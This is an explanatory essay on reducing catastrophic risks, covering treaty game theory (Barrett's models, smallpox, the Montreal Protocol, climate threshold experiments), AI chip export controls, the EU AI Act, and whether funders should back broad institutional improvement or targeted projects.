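Adaptation is more promising against people who misuse AI than against a misaligned superintelligence. Ordinary precautions assume an attacker with roughly human abilities, and might fail completely against something far more capable. Those that most need to adapt may also be the slowest to do it, since a small hospital or a poor country has few experts. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes the view that even before AI could take over, it would create problems in security, politics and biology that society's infrastructure needs much more time to handle.

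A slowdown is worth more when people are using the time to adapt. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's hospitals secure their systems each month, and attackers will have a dangerous open-weight model in six months. By then, 30 per cent of hospitals will be ready. A three-day delay would add half a percentage point, while a coordinated slowdown of a year would raise the figure to 90 per cent. Helping hospitals adapt three times as fast would also reach 90 per cent within the original six months, and would not require any AI developer to agree.

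## How can a measure be brought to nearly all the actors that matter?

Many measures do little for the first actor to adopt them unless others follow, so whether they spread depends on what each actor expects the others to do. Securing a hospital's computers is different, because it benefits the hospital even if no others do the same.

The economist Scott Barrett, who studies treaties, distinguishes cooperation from coordination. When states need to cooperate, as in cutting air pollution that drifts across borders, each would rather leave the work to others, however many take part. When they need to coordinate, each wants to do what the others are doing, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) explains that this distinction matters so much between countries because no higher authority can enforce their agreements.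 A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers staying in to leaving. Barrett (2016) calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination".

### The fourth member

Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on one of Barrett's papers, gives a simple version of his treaty model. Each of N countries either acts or does nothing. Acting costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. No country gains by acting alone, because b is less than 1, but all would gain if all acted, because bN is more than 1.

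Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, and the non-members decide separately. If there are k members and they act, each gains

bk − 1

They will therefore act only if k is greater than 1/b, so the smallest whole number above 1/b is the minimum membership for the treaty to have any effect.

Suppose there are ten countries and b is 0.3. Since 1/b is 3.33, the minimum is four. The table shows what one country gains by joining or staying out, given how many others have joined.

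| Others that have joined | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A country has an incentive to join only when exactly three others have joined, because the fourth member brings the treaty into effect. A fifth member would give up 1 for an extra benefit of 0.3, so it does better outside. The treaty therefore settles at four members, and the six countries that stay out gain more than the four that join. Together the ten gain 8, whereas they would gain 20 if everyone acted.

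With a hundred countries and the same b, the treaty would still have only four members and would achieve 4 per cent of the possible gain. It could have 84 members if b were 0.012, but full cooperation would then be worth only 0.2 to each country instead of 29. In this model, when there are many countries, most of them join only if there is little to gain from cooperating.

Real people are less selfish than the model assumes. In experiments, many players contribute if others do. But the model does show why a long list of signatures can be a poor sign of a treaty's success, because it is easy to get everyone to sign one that requires very little.

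### Why did states join the campaign against smallpox?

Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, as in the weakest-link case, but countries had unusually good incentives to do so. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 5 from keeping smallpox under control. If it eliminates the disease while other countries still have it, its payoff is only 3, because it pays for the campaign and must keep vaccinating against imported cases. If every country eliminates it, vaccination can stop everywhere and the payoff rises to 10. A country that expects the others to succeed will then want to eliminate it too.

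Coordination isn't always enough, however. In Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, the difficulty is getting the last country to eliminate the disease. As its neighbours eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad, so it has less reason to pay for elimination. Suppose elimination would cost this country 100, while the disease costs it 3 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 3 a year for ever is worth 60 today, so the country would rather keep the disease. If each of 99 other countries has to spend 1 a year on vaccination until the disease is gone, those costs are worth 1,980 today. The others would save far more than they spent if they paid the last country the missing 40, but somebody has to organise the payment. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication* treats this problem and simple coordination as the two most likely situations when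 countries consider eradicating a disease.

Smallpox was one of the easier cases. Barrett's early estimate put the benefits of eradication at about 90 times the costs, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) gives a ratio of over 400. Countries had little reason to hold out, but some couldn't eliminate the disease without help.

Raising money for that help nearly defeated the campaign. The World Health Organization's members approved the first budget by only two votes. During the first seven years, cash contributions from all donors totaled less than $200,000 a year. The campaign cost an average of $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, each rich country expected another to pay. Every country had to eliminate the disease within its own borders, and the countries with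 smallpox had little reason to free ride. Donors could free ride because the money could come from anywhere.

A funder can be very useful when the few remaining actors are willing but poor, because paying for them may complete a measure to which others have already committed far more. Small DNA suppliers that lack the money or expertise to screen their orders may be a similar case.

### Trade and the ozone layer

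Protecting the ozone layer was a cooperation problem, because every country benefited from other countries' cuts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosols and were destroying the ozone layer. It also banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members.

The trade ban changes the model. Suppose that every member of the treaty acts, and that a member and a non-member each lose 0.2 because they can no longer trade with one another. With ten countries and b still at 0.3, the gains are now as follows:

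| Others that have joined | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

If members ban trade with non-members, a country that joins while there are few members loses most of its trading partners. Once seven others have joined, staying out is worse than joining, so the rest join too. The trade ban thus turns a cooperation problem into a coordination problem with a tipping point.

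It has also created a new danger, which is that no country wants to join first. A minimum participation rule removes this danger, because if the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have joined, a country can sign early without losing any trade. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries had joined, together responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) interprets this rule as what got countries past the tipping point.

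The protocol had other attractions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that it limited consumption as well as production, so factories could not move abroad and export CFCs back to members. Poor countries had more time to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. Payments alone would probably not have been enough, because something would still have had to make rich countries pay.

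*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that the Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations. By the time the OECD reviewed the protocol's trade measures, 163 countries had ratified the agreement. India at first refused to join because it planned to produce more CFCs. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the protocol's fund had offered to help with the costs (Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

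Some experts give more credit to DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs. Its patents had expired, and it stood to profit from selling replacements. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, says the industry opposed the treaty until countries signed it, and only then discovered how many alternatives to CFCs existed. These accounts are compatible, because the treaty guaranteed a market for products that companies previously had little reason to develop.

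Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable, because ozone loss harmed every country and the substitutes were cheap. This makes it hard to know how much the trade ban contributed. The best evidence that it mattered is a study by Wagner, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite. It found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the protocol, as one would expect with a tipping point. Under ordinary free riding, early adoption would have made others less keen to join.

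### Why climate treaties have done less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions but gave them little reason to comply. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period needed its own consent, so it could demand a generous one. It could also exceed its limit again and carry the penalty forward. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its limit.

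Trade agreements do better because the injured country can punish the offender. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit in response to illegal American tariffs on steel. The United States dropped its tariffs before the European ones took effect.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and others review its progress. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Barrett and his colleague Astrid Dannenberg tested this design on groups of five volunteers. When players could rate one another's efforts, they proposed higher targets and pledged more, but gave only slightly more. Countries can also leave the Paris Agreement easily. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

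Protecting the climate with a trade ban would be much harder than protecting the ozone layer with one. CFCs went into a fairly narrow range of products, whereas fossil fuels go into making almost everything. A ban or tariff severe enough to change a large country's energy policy would also hurt the countries that imposed it, and the target might retaliate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments on linking trade to a public good, players attempted the link more often when any one of them could impose it, but succeeded more often when it needed a majority. Requiring a majority gave better results overall.

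Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the main obstacle to climate action is fossil fuel companies' capture of domestic politics, rather than free riding. If she is right, a well-designed treaty won't help much until somebody defeats or compensates those who would lose from it. The same could be true of a treaty on AI, which would also threaten some very rich companies.

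### Can fear of catastrophe hold a group together?

If everyone knew the exact threshold for disaster, fear of crossing it might get them to cooperate without a trade ban. In an early test by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, students in groups of six each received €40, and each group had to contribute a total of €120 to a common pot over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups succeeded. When the chance of loss was 50 per cent, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did. The last result is unsurprising, because a player who gave nothing could then expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for paying a fair share.

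The players could not talk to each other. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) argues that a treaty would have saved the groups that failed when the risk was 90 per cent. Suppose all six players sign up to pay €20 each, and then one leaves. The other five could cut their total to €84, or €16.80 each, and keep €23.20 each. The sixth would have to pay the remaining €36 and keep only €4. He would have kept €20 by staying, so nobody leaves. The argument holds only if the five can commit themselves first and the sixth then pays. He has little reason to pay, since he could expect to keep the same €4 on average if he let the catastrophe happen.

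In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate, in 40 groups of ten students. Each player had €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the other ten at €1 each. Every chip earned all ten players €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then made their real contributions.

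If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6. A player who bought none would save that but lose €15 when the group fell short, plus €0.75 in earnings from the missing chips. A player therefore loses money by free riding, provided that the others do their share. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

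In another version, the loss was fixed but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. No group avoided the catastrophe, and the average group bought only 77 chips. Groups did no better in a final version, where both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues count four of these 20 groups as successes, but those four had only cut the chance of catastrophe to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four suffered it.

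When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the usual €0.05. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but its buyer spends €1 and gets back only €0.20, so the players are back in a cooperation problem.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty it takes to cause this. The expensive chips are worth buying if

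range of possible thresholds ≤ X / (c − b)

where X is the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the €0.05 that each chip earns. With these payoffs the limit is 15.8 chips. The table compares groups on either side of it, with ten groups in each row. The second column follows from the payoffs, and the last two give the results.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer (€) | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged (per cent) |
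|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15.05 (if it is the last one needed) | 8 | 98 |
| 145–155 | 1.55 | 4 | 80 |
| 140–160 | 0.80 | 0 | 55 |
| 135–165 | 0.55 | 0 | 46 |
| 100–200 | 0.20 | 0 | 18 |

The six groups in the second row that fell short still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe. Widening the range by ten more chips made catastrophe certain for every group.

This is discouraging for several existential risks. Nobody knows how contagious the next pandemic will be, so nobody knows how many buildings would need air-cleaning lamps to stop it. Nor does anyone know how capable an AI has to be before it is too dangerous to build. Negotiators can write a definite limit into a treaty, as they did with two degrees of warming, but everybody knows that slightly exceeding it won't necessarily cause a disaster.

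The formula also gives some reason for hope. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, buying the expensive chips would be worthwhile even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, as long as the others bought them too. The losses from an existential catastrophe would be far larger relative to the cost of most measures. Governments that took these losses seriously might therefore coordinate despite great uncertainty about the threshold, though a government that cares mainly about the next election may not count most of the loss. An uncertain threshold also seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when damage grows gradually.

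Like the weakest-link games, these experiments involved small sums, and they are better evidence of how incentives change than of how often real treaties will fail.

### AI chips as a chokepoint

Sometimes a few actors can impose a measure on everyone else, which makes a worldwide agreement less necessary. Advanced AI chips are the best current example, because their production depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory the chips need. These six companies answer mainly to the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

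Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. The rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. The Netherlands has not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan added controls on other equipment.

The United States has since loosened some of its rules. The Commerce Department had expected to refuse applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. It limited the volume of sales, among other conditions, and kept stricter rules for newer chips.

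Chinese companies can still get computing power despite these controls. Smugglers buy chips through front companies in other countries, and in December 2025 American prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which may be legal, or buy from Huawei and other domestic designers, whose chips are less advanced but improving.

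Such leaks add up. Suppose a country would buy a million top chips if it could. Under the controls, it smuggles 100,000, rents another 100,000 abroad and makes 500,000 of its own, each 40 per cent as powerful as a top chip. It then has the equivalent of 400,000 top chips, so the controls have cut its computing power by 60 per cent. If that power would otherwise double every year, the country is about 16 months behind where it would have been. If the exporters then license 300,000 older chips, each half as powerful as a top chip, the delay shrinks to about ten months.

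This is a useful delay, not a ban. Using the chokepoint also weakens it, because every restriction gives the excluded country another reason to develop substitutes. Its government may also tell companies to buy these substitutes even when foreign chips are available, as China's did in 2025.

Policy can change faster than technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration cancelled it in May, days before companies had to comply. A measure that needs only a few governments can fail if one of them reverses its policy.

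Export rules on chips also don't control how buyers use them, so they do nothing to make a reckless developer in a favoured country more careful. To spread a safety measure, the suppliers or their governments would have to attach conditions to the sale, such as requiring buyers to report very large training runs or accept inspections. These conditions would reach nearly every developer that needs advanced chips in large numbers, including those that would never have signed a treaty. They would do little about people who run an existing open-weight model on a modest number of ordinary chips.

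### The EU AI Act and the pull of a large market

A large market can also spread a rule to foreign companies, as the American market may do for DNA screening. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Only a few companies have trained such models.

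These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

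A company will follow the Act's rules worldwide if doing so costs less than the profit it makes in Europe and less than following them only in Europe, including the cost of any separate version of the product. It will leave Europe if its profit there is smaller than both of these costs.

Suppose E is €500 million. If a safety test costs €200 million and making a separate European version would cost €250 million, the company will test the model for the whole world. Now suppose the rules would also delay the release by three months, which would cost €400 million in lost sales if the delay were worldwide, but €50 million if it were only in Europe. W is then €600 million and S is €300 million, so the company will release the model on time elsewhere and late in Europe.

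Rules about how to train and test a model are therefore likely to spread further than rules about when to release it. A company trains a model once, and after making it safer would have little reason to sell Americans a more dangerous version. But it can easily hold back a product in one region, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some models that handle images out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

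The Act can only be so strict in practice, because developers could leave the European market, and European businesses would complain if they lost the best models. Some developers can ignore it because they have no plans to sell in Europe. The Act also exempts models built only for research, and largely misses those that a company uses only internally. Missing internal models is a serious gap if companies use the most dangerous systems to speed up their own research before releasing anything. As methods improve, developers may also be able to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, although the Commission can add models below that threshold to the list.

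Politics could also weaken the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, after companies complained about the burden. The proposal left most of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged, but later Commissions and parliaments may weaken them. The American government has threatened tariffs in response to European digital regulation, so trade pressure, which brought countries into the Montreal Protocol, could also push the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

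## Is it better to strengthen institutions broadly or to fund targeted projects?

A law such as the AI Act deals with a danger that lawmakers could already see. A funder who doubts that people will see the next danger in time might prefer to fund better governments, schools or forecasting, any of which could help against many dangers. Beckstead wrote in 2013 that nobody knew whether the best ways of shaping the far future were broad or targeted, and called this a major gap in knowledge. The question is still open, but the answer seems to depend mainly on how far off the danger is and how many people a broad project has to influence.

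### The case for broad work

The argument for broad work has three premises:

- Nobody can foresee most of the threats that will matter.
- General capacity, such as good judgement and the ability to cooperate, helps against nearly all of them.
- Broad efforts to improve the world have done more good than past attempts to steer the distant future.

If all of this is true, a funder should build capacity and let later generations use it against whatever they face.

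In a 1973 passage quoted on the EA Forum, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and then, "Can we foresee the technology of the next century?" The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knew nothing of modern physics, economics or computing. The altruist would almost certainly have chosen the wrong problem to work on, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and good institutions would be useful. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who worried about the end of the world. He might have spent his life studying the Devil, but he would have done more good by contributing to science or trade, which eventually led to vaccines and rockets.

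Beckstead makes a similar comparison by imagining someone in 1500 who reads a novel that features a telephone and wants future people to have rapid long-distance communication. That person would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, than to draft designs for telephones.

Beckstead was discussing how to achieve infinitely good outcomes, and the comparison works less well for existential risk. If nobody invents the telephone in one century, somebody can invent it in the next, but a civilisation that fails to prevent an existential catastrophe gets no second attempt. The comparison also assumes that nobody can yet do much about the goal directly, whereas people can already act directly on several of today's dangers.

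### How far ahead can people see?

In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney says there is essentially no evidence that people can make accurate and interesting predictions more than a century ahead. Even over a few years, they aren't very good at predicting social change. *Can we know what to do about AI?* describes the worry that highly targeted action on a distant event might have no lasting effect, miss its target or even backfire.

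However, most funders are trying to prevent catastrophes within decades, not centuries. When Smart asked his question, people were already discussing some of the technologies that now cause concern. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines, and in 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of recombining DNA. But many other predictions of the time were wrong, and a funder in 1973 would have struggled to tell which to believe.

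According to an EA Forum summary of *The Precipice*, Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries are misleading because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. The imaginary altruists of 1500 and 1800 had few specific risks to work on, whereas someone today can work on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

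Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) adds that people shouldn't assume they already have the knowledge and tools to manage dangers from new technologies. It therefore recommends making research into these dangers an early priority. For example, good general institutions would not have been enough to discover that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, because that required research on mirror bacteria.

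Ord's reply justifies work on the dangers people have already identified, but it can't show that the list is complete. A well-informed person in 1930 could have listed the main threats to civilisation without including nuclear weapons.

Still, a forecast doesn't have to be very good to justify a targeted project. Suppose such a project would cut the risk from one danger by 20 per cent, while a broad project of the same cost would cut the risk from every danger by 1 per cent. The targeted project removes more risk as long as the danger it targets makes up over 5 per cent of the total risk, so a funder could be badly wrong about the size of that danger and still choose correctly.

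### Does general capacity make the world safer?

Better information, better motives and more ability to coordinate would probably have helped people handle past problems such as the 1918 influenza, the damage to the ozone layer, the nuclear arms race and the 2008 financial crisis.

It is harder to say the same of wealth and technical skill, which helped people invent CFCs as well as replace them. Better biology likewise helps both vaccine makers and anyone trying to make a pathogen.

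Beckstead roughly estimated how faster progress might affect existential risk. Suppose that in the next 100 years there is a 1 per cent chance of a war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that this causes extinction. The total risk of extinction is then one in a million. If faster progress took humanity through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk would fall by about a hundredth of that, which is one in 100 million. If civilisation has an expected future of 10 billion years, this reduction is worth 100 years of civilisation.

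Beckstead accepts that another calculation could give the opposite result. His own calculation assumes that the danger accumulates over time, as it does with asteroids. If the danger instead comes with each new technology, faster progress doesn't change the number of dangerous technologies and may leave less time to prepare for them.

For example, suppose that a dangerous technology is 20 years away and the safeguards against it are 25 years away, so the world will be exposed for five years. If progress on both were a quarter faster, the technology would arrive in 16 years and the safeguards in 20, and the world would be exposed for four years. But if only the technology sped up, it would be exposed for nine years. Laws and international agreements rarely speed up when research does, so economic growth is a doubtful way to reduce the risks that Ord considers largest, and better coordination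 is a safer choice.

Ordinary good works may have little effect on the distant future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney compare the view that only a few kinds of action affect it much with the view that nearly all our choices do, and reach no firm conclusion. If the first view is right, funders can't assume that useful work in health or education also makes existential catastrophe less likely.

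### Is the record of broad work really better?

In the examples from 1500 and 1800, a broad effort, modern science, succeeded where targeted efforts failed. Other broad efforts went terribly wrong. Marx, one of Smart's examples, wanted to transform society's institutions, and regimes that claimed to follow him killed tens of millions of people. Beckstead lists Marxism, Christianity and the US Constitution as possible examples of things that changed the course of history but might easily not have happened. He doubts that anyone could have predicted the long-term effects of Jesus's life. If the effects of broad movements are that unpredictable, it is risky to start one in the hope that it will reduce existential risk.

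The examples also leave out targeted work on dangers that people could already see. Health workers eradicated smallpox, governments phased out CFCs, and astronomers found nearly all the largest nearby asteroids. These campaigns didn't need a forecast of the distant future, but they did need science, wealth and functioning governments, which earlier generations had built for other reasons. This history suggests that broad and targeted work depend on each other, but it is little help in deciding which should get the next million dollars.

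### Does broad work already get enough money?

According to EA Forum, Ord also replies that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. Targeted work is therefore so much more neglected that even people who disagree somewhat about the merits of the two should favour it.

People often assume that each doubling of the money spent on a problem does about the same amount of good. If so, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Suppose the world spends $1 trillion on broad work and $50 million on targeted work, or 20,000 times as much on broad work. An extra dollar would then do as much good in broad work as in targeted work only if doubling broad spending did 20,000 times as much good as doubling targeted spending.

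But much of the trillion does little to prevent catastrophes. Schools mostly provide literacy, qualifications and childcare. Few lessons teach future officials to judge unprecedented risks, or help rival states trust each other's inspectors. If only a thousandth of broad spending built such skills and trust, the ratio would be 20 to one. Ord's argument is therefore strong against giving to general education or economic growth, but much weaker against neglected kinds of broad work, such as training government forecasters.

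Beckstead had become less sceptical of targeted work by 2017, according to *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017). He was then making grants for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. He still thought that better forecasting and perhaps better education could lead to wiser decisions, but found it "a lot fuzzier" to say exactly what to do about this. The case for preventing a specific catastrophe seemed more straightforward to him.

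### What would it be worth to improve a powerful institution?

The boldest figures for broad work come from the Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* (2022), which profiled 41 important institutions and modelled what a well-designed $100 million effort could achieve at each. It put total existential risk over the next century at about 8 per cent and estimated that the 41 efforts could remove up to 1.2 percentage points of it.

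Over 70 per cent of this benefit came from ten institutions:

- three parts of the US government (the Executive Office of the President, the National Security Council and Congress)
- the European Union and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party
- five technology companies or divisions (Alphabet, Amazon, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI).

On average, each of the ten $100 million efforts would have up to about a 0.08% (1-in-1,200) chance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

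The National Security Council shows how the figures could be so high. It has a staff in the low hundreds, but it coordinates American defence, diplomacy and intelligence, and it led the government's response to Ebola in 2014–16. Better planning there in quiet years could help in many kinds of crisis. A project to improve the council would be broad, in that it addressed many dangers, but it would need to change the behaviour of very few people.

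The Effective Institutions Project asks readers not to take its numbers literally. The study took 250 to 300 hours. The figures are closer to an upper limit than a prediction, and they leave out any harm a campaign might do by accident. The Project based the 8 per cent on looking over a database of other people's estimates. The figures for AI in that database were much higher than the rest, which is largely why institutions involved in AI dominate the list.

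The ranking therefore relies on a forecast about a particular danger, which is what broad work is supposed to avoid. It also became outdated quickly. Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies, isn't in the top ten, and the study mentions it only when noting that safety researchers had left OpenAI to found it.

Commenters on the study asked how anyone would influence Amazon or the White House. Ian David Moss, who led the project, replied that detailed strategies would come later. He also thought one critic was overrating the difficulty, and mentioned that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the President's chief of staff. But getting an introduction is much easier than changing how the White House makes decisions, and that chief of staff left in 2023.

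Another commenter pointed out that an institution that is easy to change is also easy to change back. For example, a new president can quickly undo a predecessor's reorganisation of the White House. If the risk were spread evenly over the century and each improvement lasted ten years, the benefit would be a tenth of the estimate.

Evidence from ordinary reforms is also discouraging. SDG Action's *Building effective institutions* cites an analysis by Matt Andrews, who found that projects to reform institutions in developing countries had only about a 50-50 chance of improving them. GSDRC's *What do we know?* lists lessons that experts have drawn from such reforms: successful ones started with a specific problem, unwritten rules could undermine reforms that ignored them, and small, adaptive steps could build momentum.

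This advice makes broad work look more like targeted work. Effective Institutions Project suggests, among other ideas, a unit within the National Security Council for existential risks from new technologies, and better education about AI safety for Alphabet's board. Its own funding has also been targeted. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work* describes a grant of $400,000 over two years, specifically for work on AI governance.

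### Collective intelligence

Another broad approach is to improve collective intelligence, which *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes as a group's ability to perform many kinds of task, especially by combining information that its members hold separately. The paper compares improving this ability to giving a tightrope walker a balancing pole, which helps whatever the cause of the wobble.

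In experiments, researchers gave small groups tasks such as brainstorming, negotiation, mathematics and moral reasoning. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual intelligence. Groups did better if members were good at reading social cues and spoke for roughly equal amounts of time.

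Groups also do better when members bring different knowledge, and worse when they copy one another. Statistics helps to explain why. If n people each make an estimate with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single estimate's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error stays above half that of a single estimate, however many people take part. Adding members therefore helps little if they all read the same reports and trust the same experts.

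Yang and Sandberg describe several uses in a crisis. A prediction market, in which people bet on future events, forecast rates of epidemic disease better than extrapolation from past trends did. In another experiment, teams competed to find ten weather balloons at unknown places across the United States. The winning team found them all in less than nine hours, partly because it rewarded people for recruiting likely searchers as well as for finding balloons. Yang and Sandberg suggest that similar methods could find people carrying a pathogen, although carriers may have reasons to hide.

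These methods are less suited to existential risk than to smaller disasters. A market can't reward someone for predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. Yang and Sandberg also think that central control may work better than loose networks for preparation, especially when people must avoid a disaster at all costs. They acknowledge that most studies concern routine tasks such as brainstorming and medical diagnosis. Future research will have to determine whether the same factors help in an urgent, high-stakes crisis.

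### Why everyday benefits matter

A practical advantage of collective intelligence is that people can use it every day. A government forecasting team can predict both next winter's influenza and the next pandemic. Voters and ministers see the results, so the team is easier to fund. It also gets regular practice and can discover its mistakes before a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to physical infrastructure, such as the far-UVC lamps, which would pay for themselves in an ordinary winter if the models are right.

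A system that only helps in a catastrophe may not last until one happens. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the chance that a system is still running after a given time depends on the chance each year that somebody closes it.

| Chance of closure each year (per cent) | Still running after 10 years (per cent) | After 20 years (per cent) | After 40 years (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
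| 10 | 35 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 36 | 13 |
| 2 | 82 | 67 | 45 |

If everyday benefits cut a system's yearly chance of closure from 10 to 2 per cent, it is over five times as likely to still exist in 20 years. This could easily make up for a design that is somewhat worse at handling catastrophes.

There are two drawbacks. First, everyday users may shape the system to suit themselves. A hospital that runs efficiently in normal times, for example, has few of the empty beds it would need in a pandemic. Second, somebody else may be willing to pay for a system that is useful every day, in which case a funder concerned with existential risk could pay only for the extra features that ordinary users don't need. If a city already tests its sewage for known viruses, the funder might pay to add a search for unknown ones.

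### What can go wrong with large institutions?

Broad work, such as improving schools, is often slow. A child who starts school at five in 2027 might be running a government department at 45, in 2067. Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. Better schools would come too late to help with that transition, though they may help with what follows.

Large institutions also have many purposes. A budget for "resilience" may pay for flood defences and cybersecurity, which are worthwhile but have little effect on existential risk. The Effective Institutions Project observes a similar problem with reforms, such as forecasting, that supporters promote to every institution. Adoption can depend as much on which institutions are interested as on where the reform would do the most good.

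Political reversal is a particular problem because power is so concentrated. Effective Institutions Project's *Navigating the new reality in DC* describes a later survey in which nearly half of the experts put the US President, Congress or both among the world's five most important institutions. American voters can replace the President every four years and the whole House of Representatives every two.

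An institution with a wide reach also spreads its mistakes widely. In March 2020 WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Many governments gave similar advice, and schools and offices cleaned surfaces when they should have improved ventilation. If countries had decided separately, more of them might have been wrong, but a few would probably have got it right early enough for others to learn from them.

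### What can go wrong with small projects?

A targeted project is worth little if the forecast behind it is wrong. A refuge designed for a pandemic may be useless in a nuclear winter, and a screening system for long pieces of DNA loses much of its value if attackers switch to short ones. The people working on the project may also be slow to notice that the forecast is wrong, because their careers depend on it.

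Small projects also rely on a few people. So few specialists work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis that a handful of departures could set the field back by years. Even a famous group can close. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg and Beckstead all worked, produced much of the early research on existential risk. The university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024.

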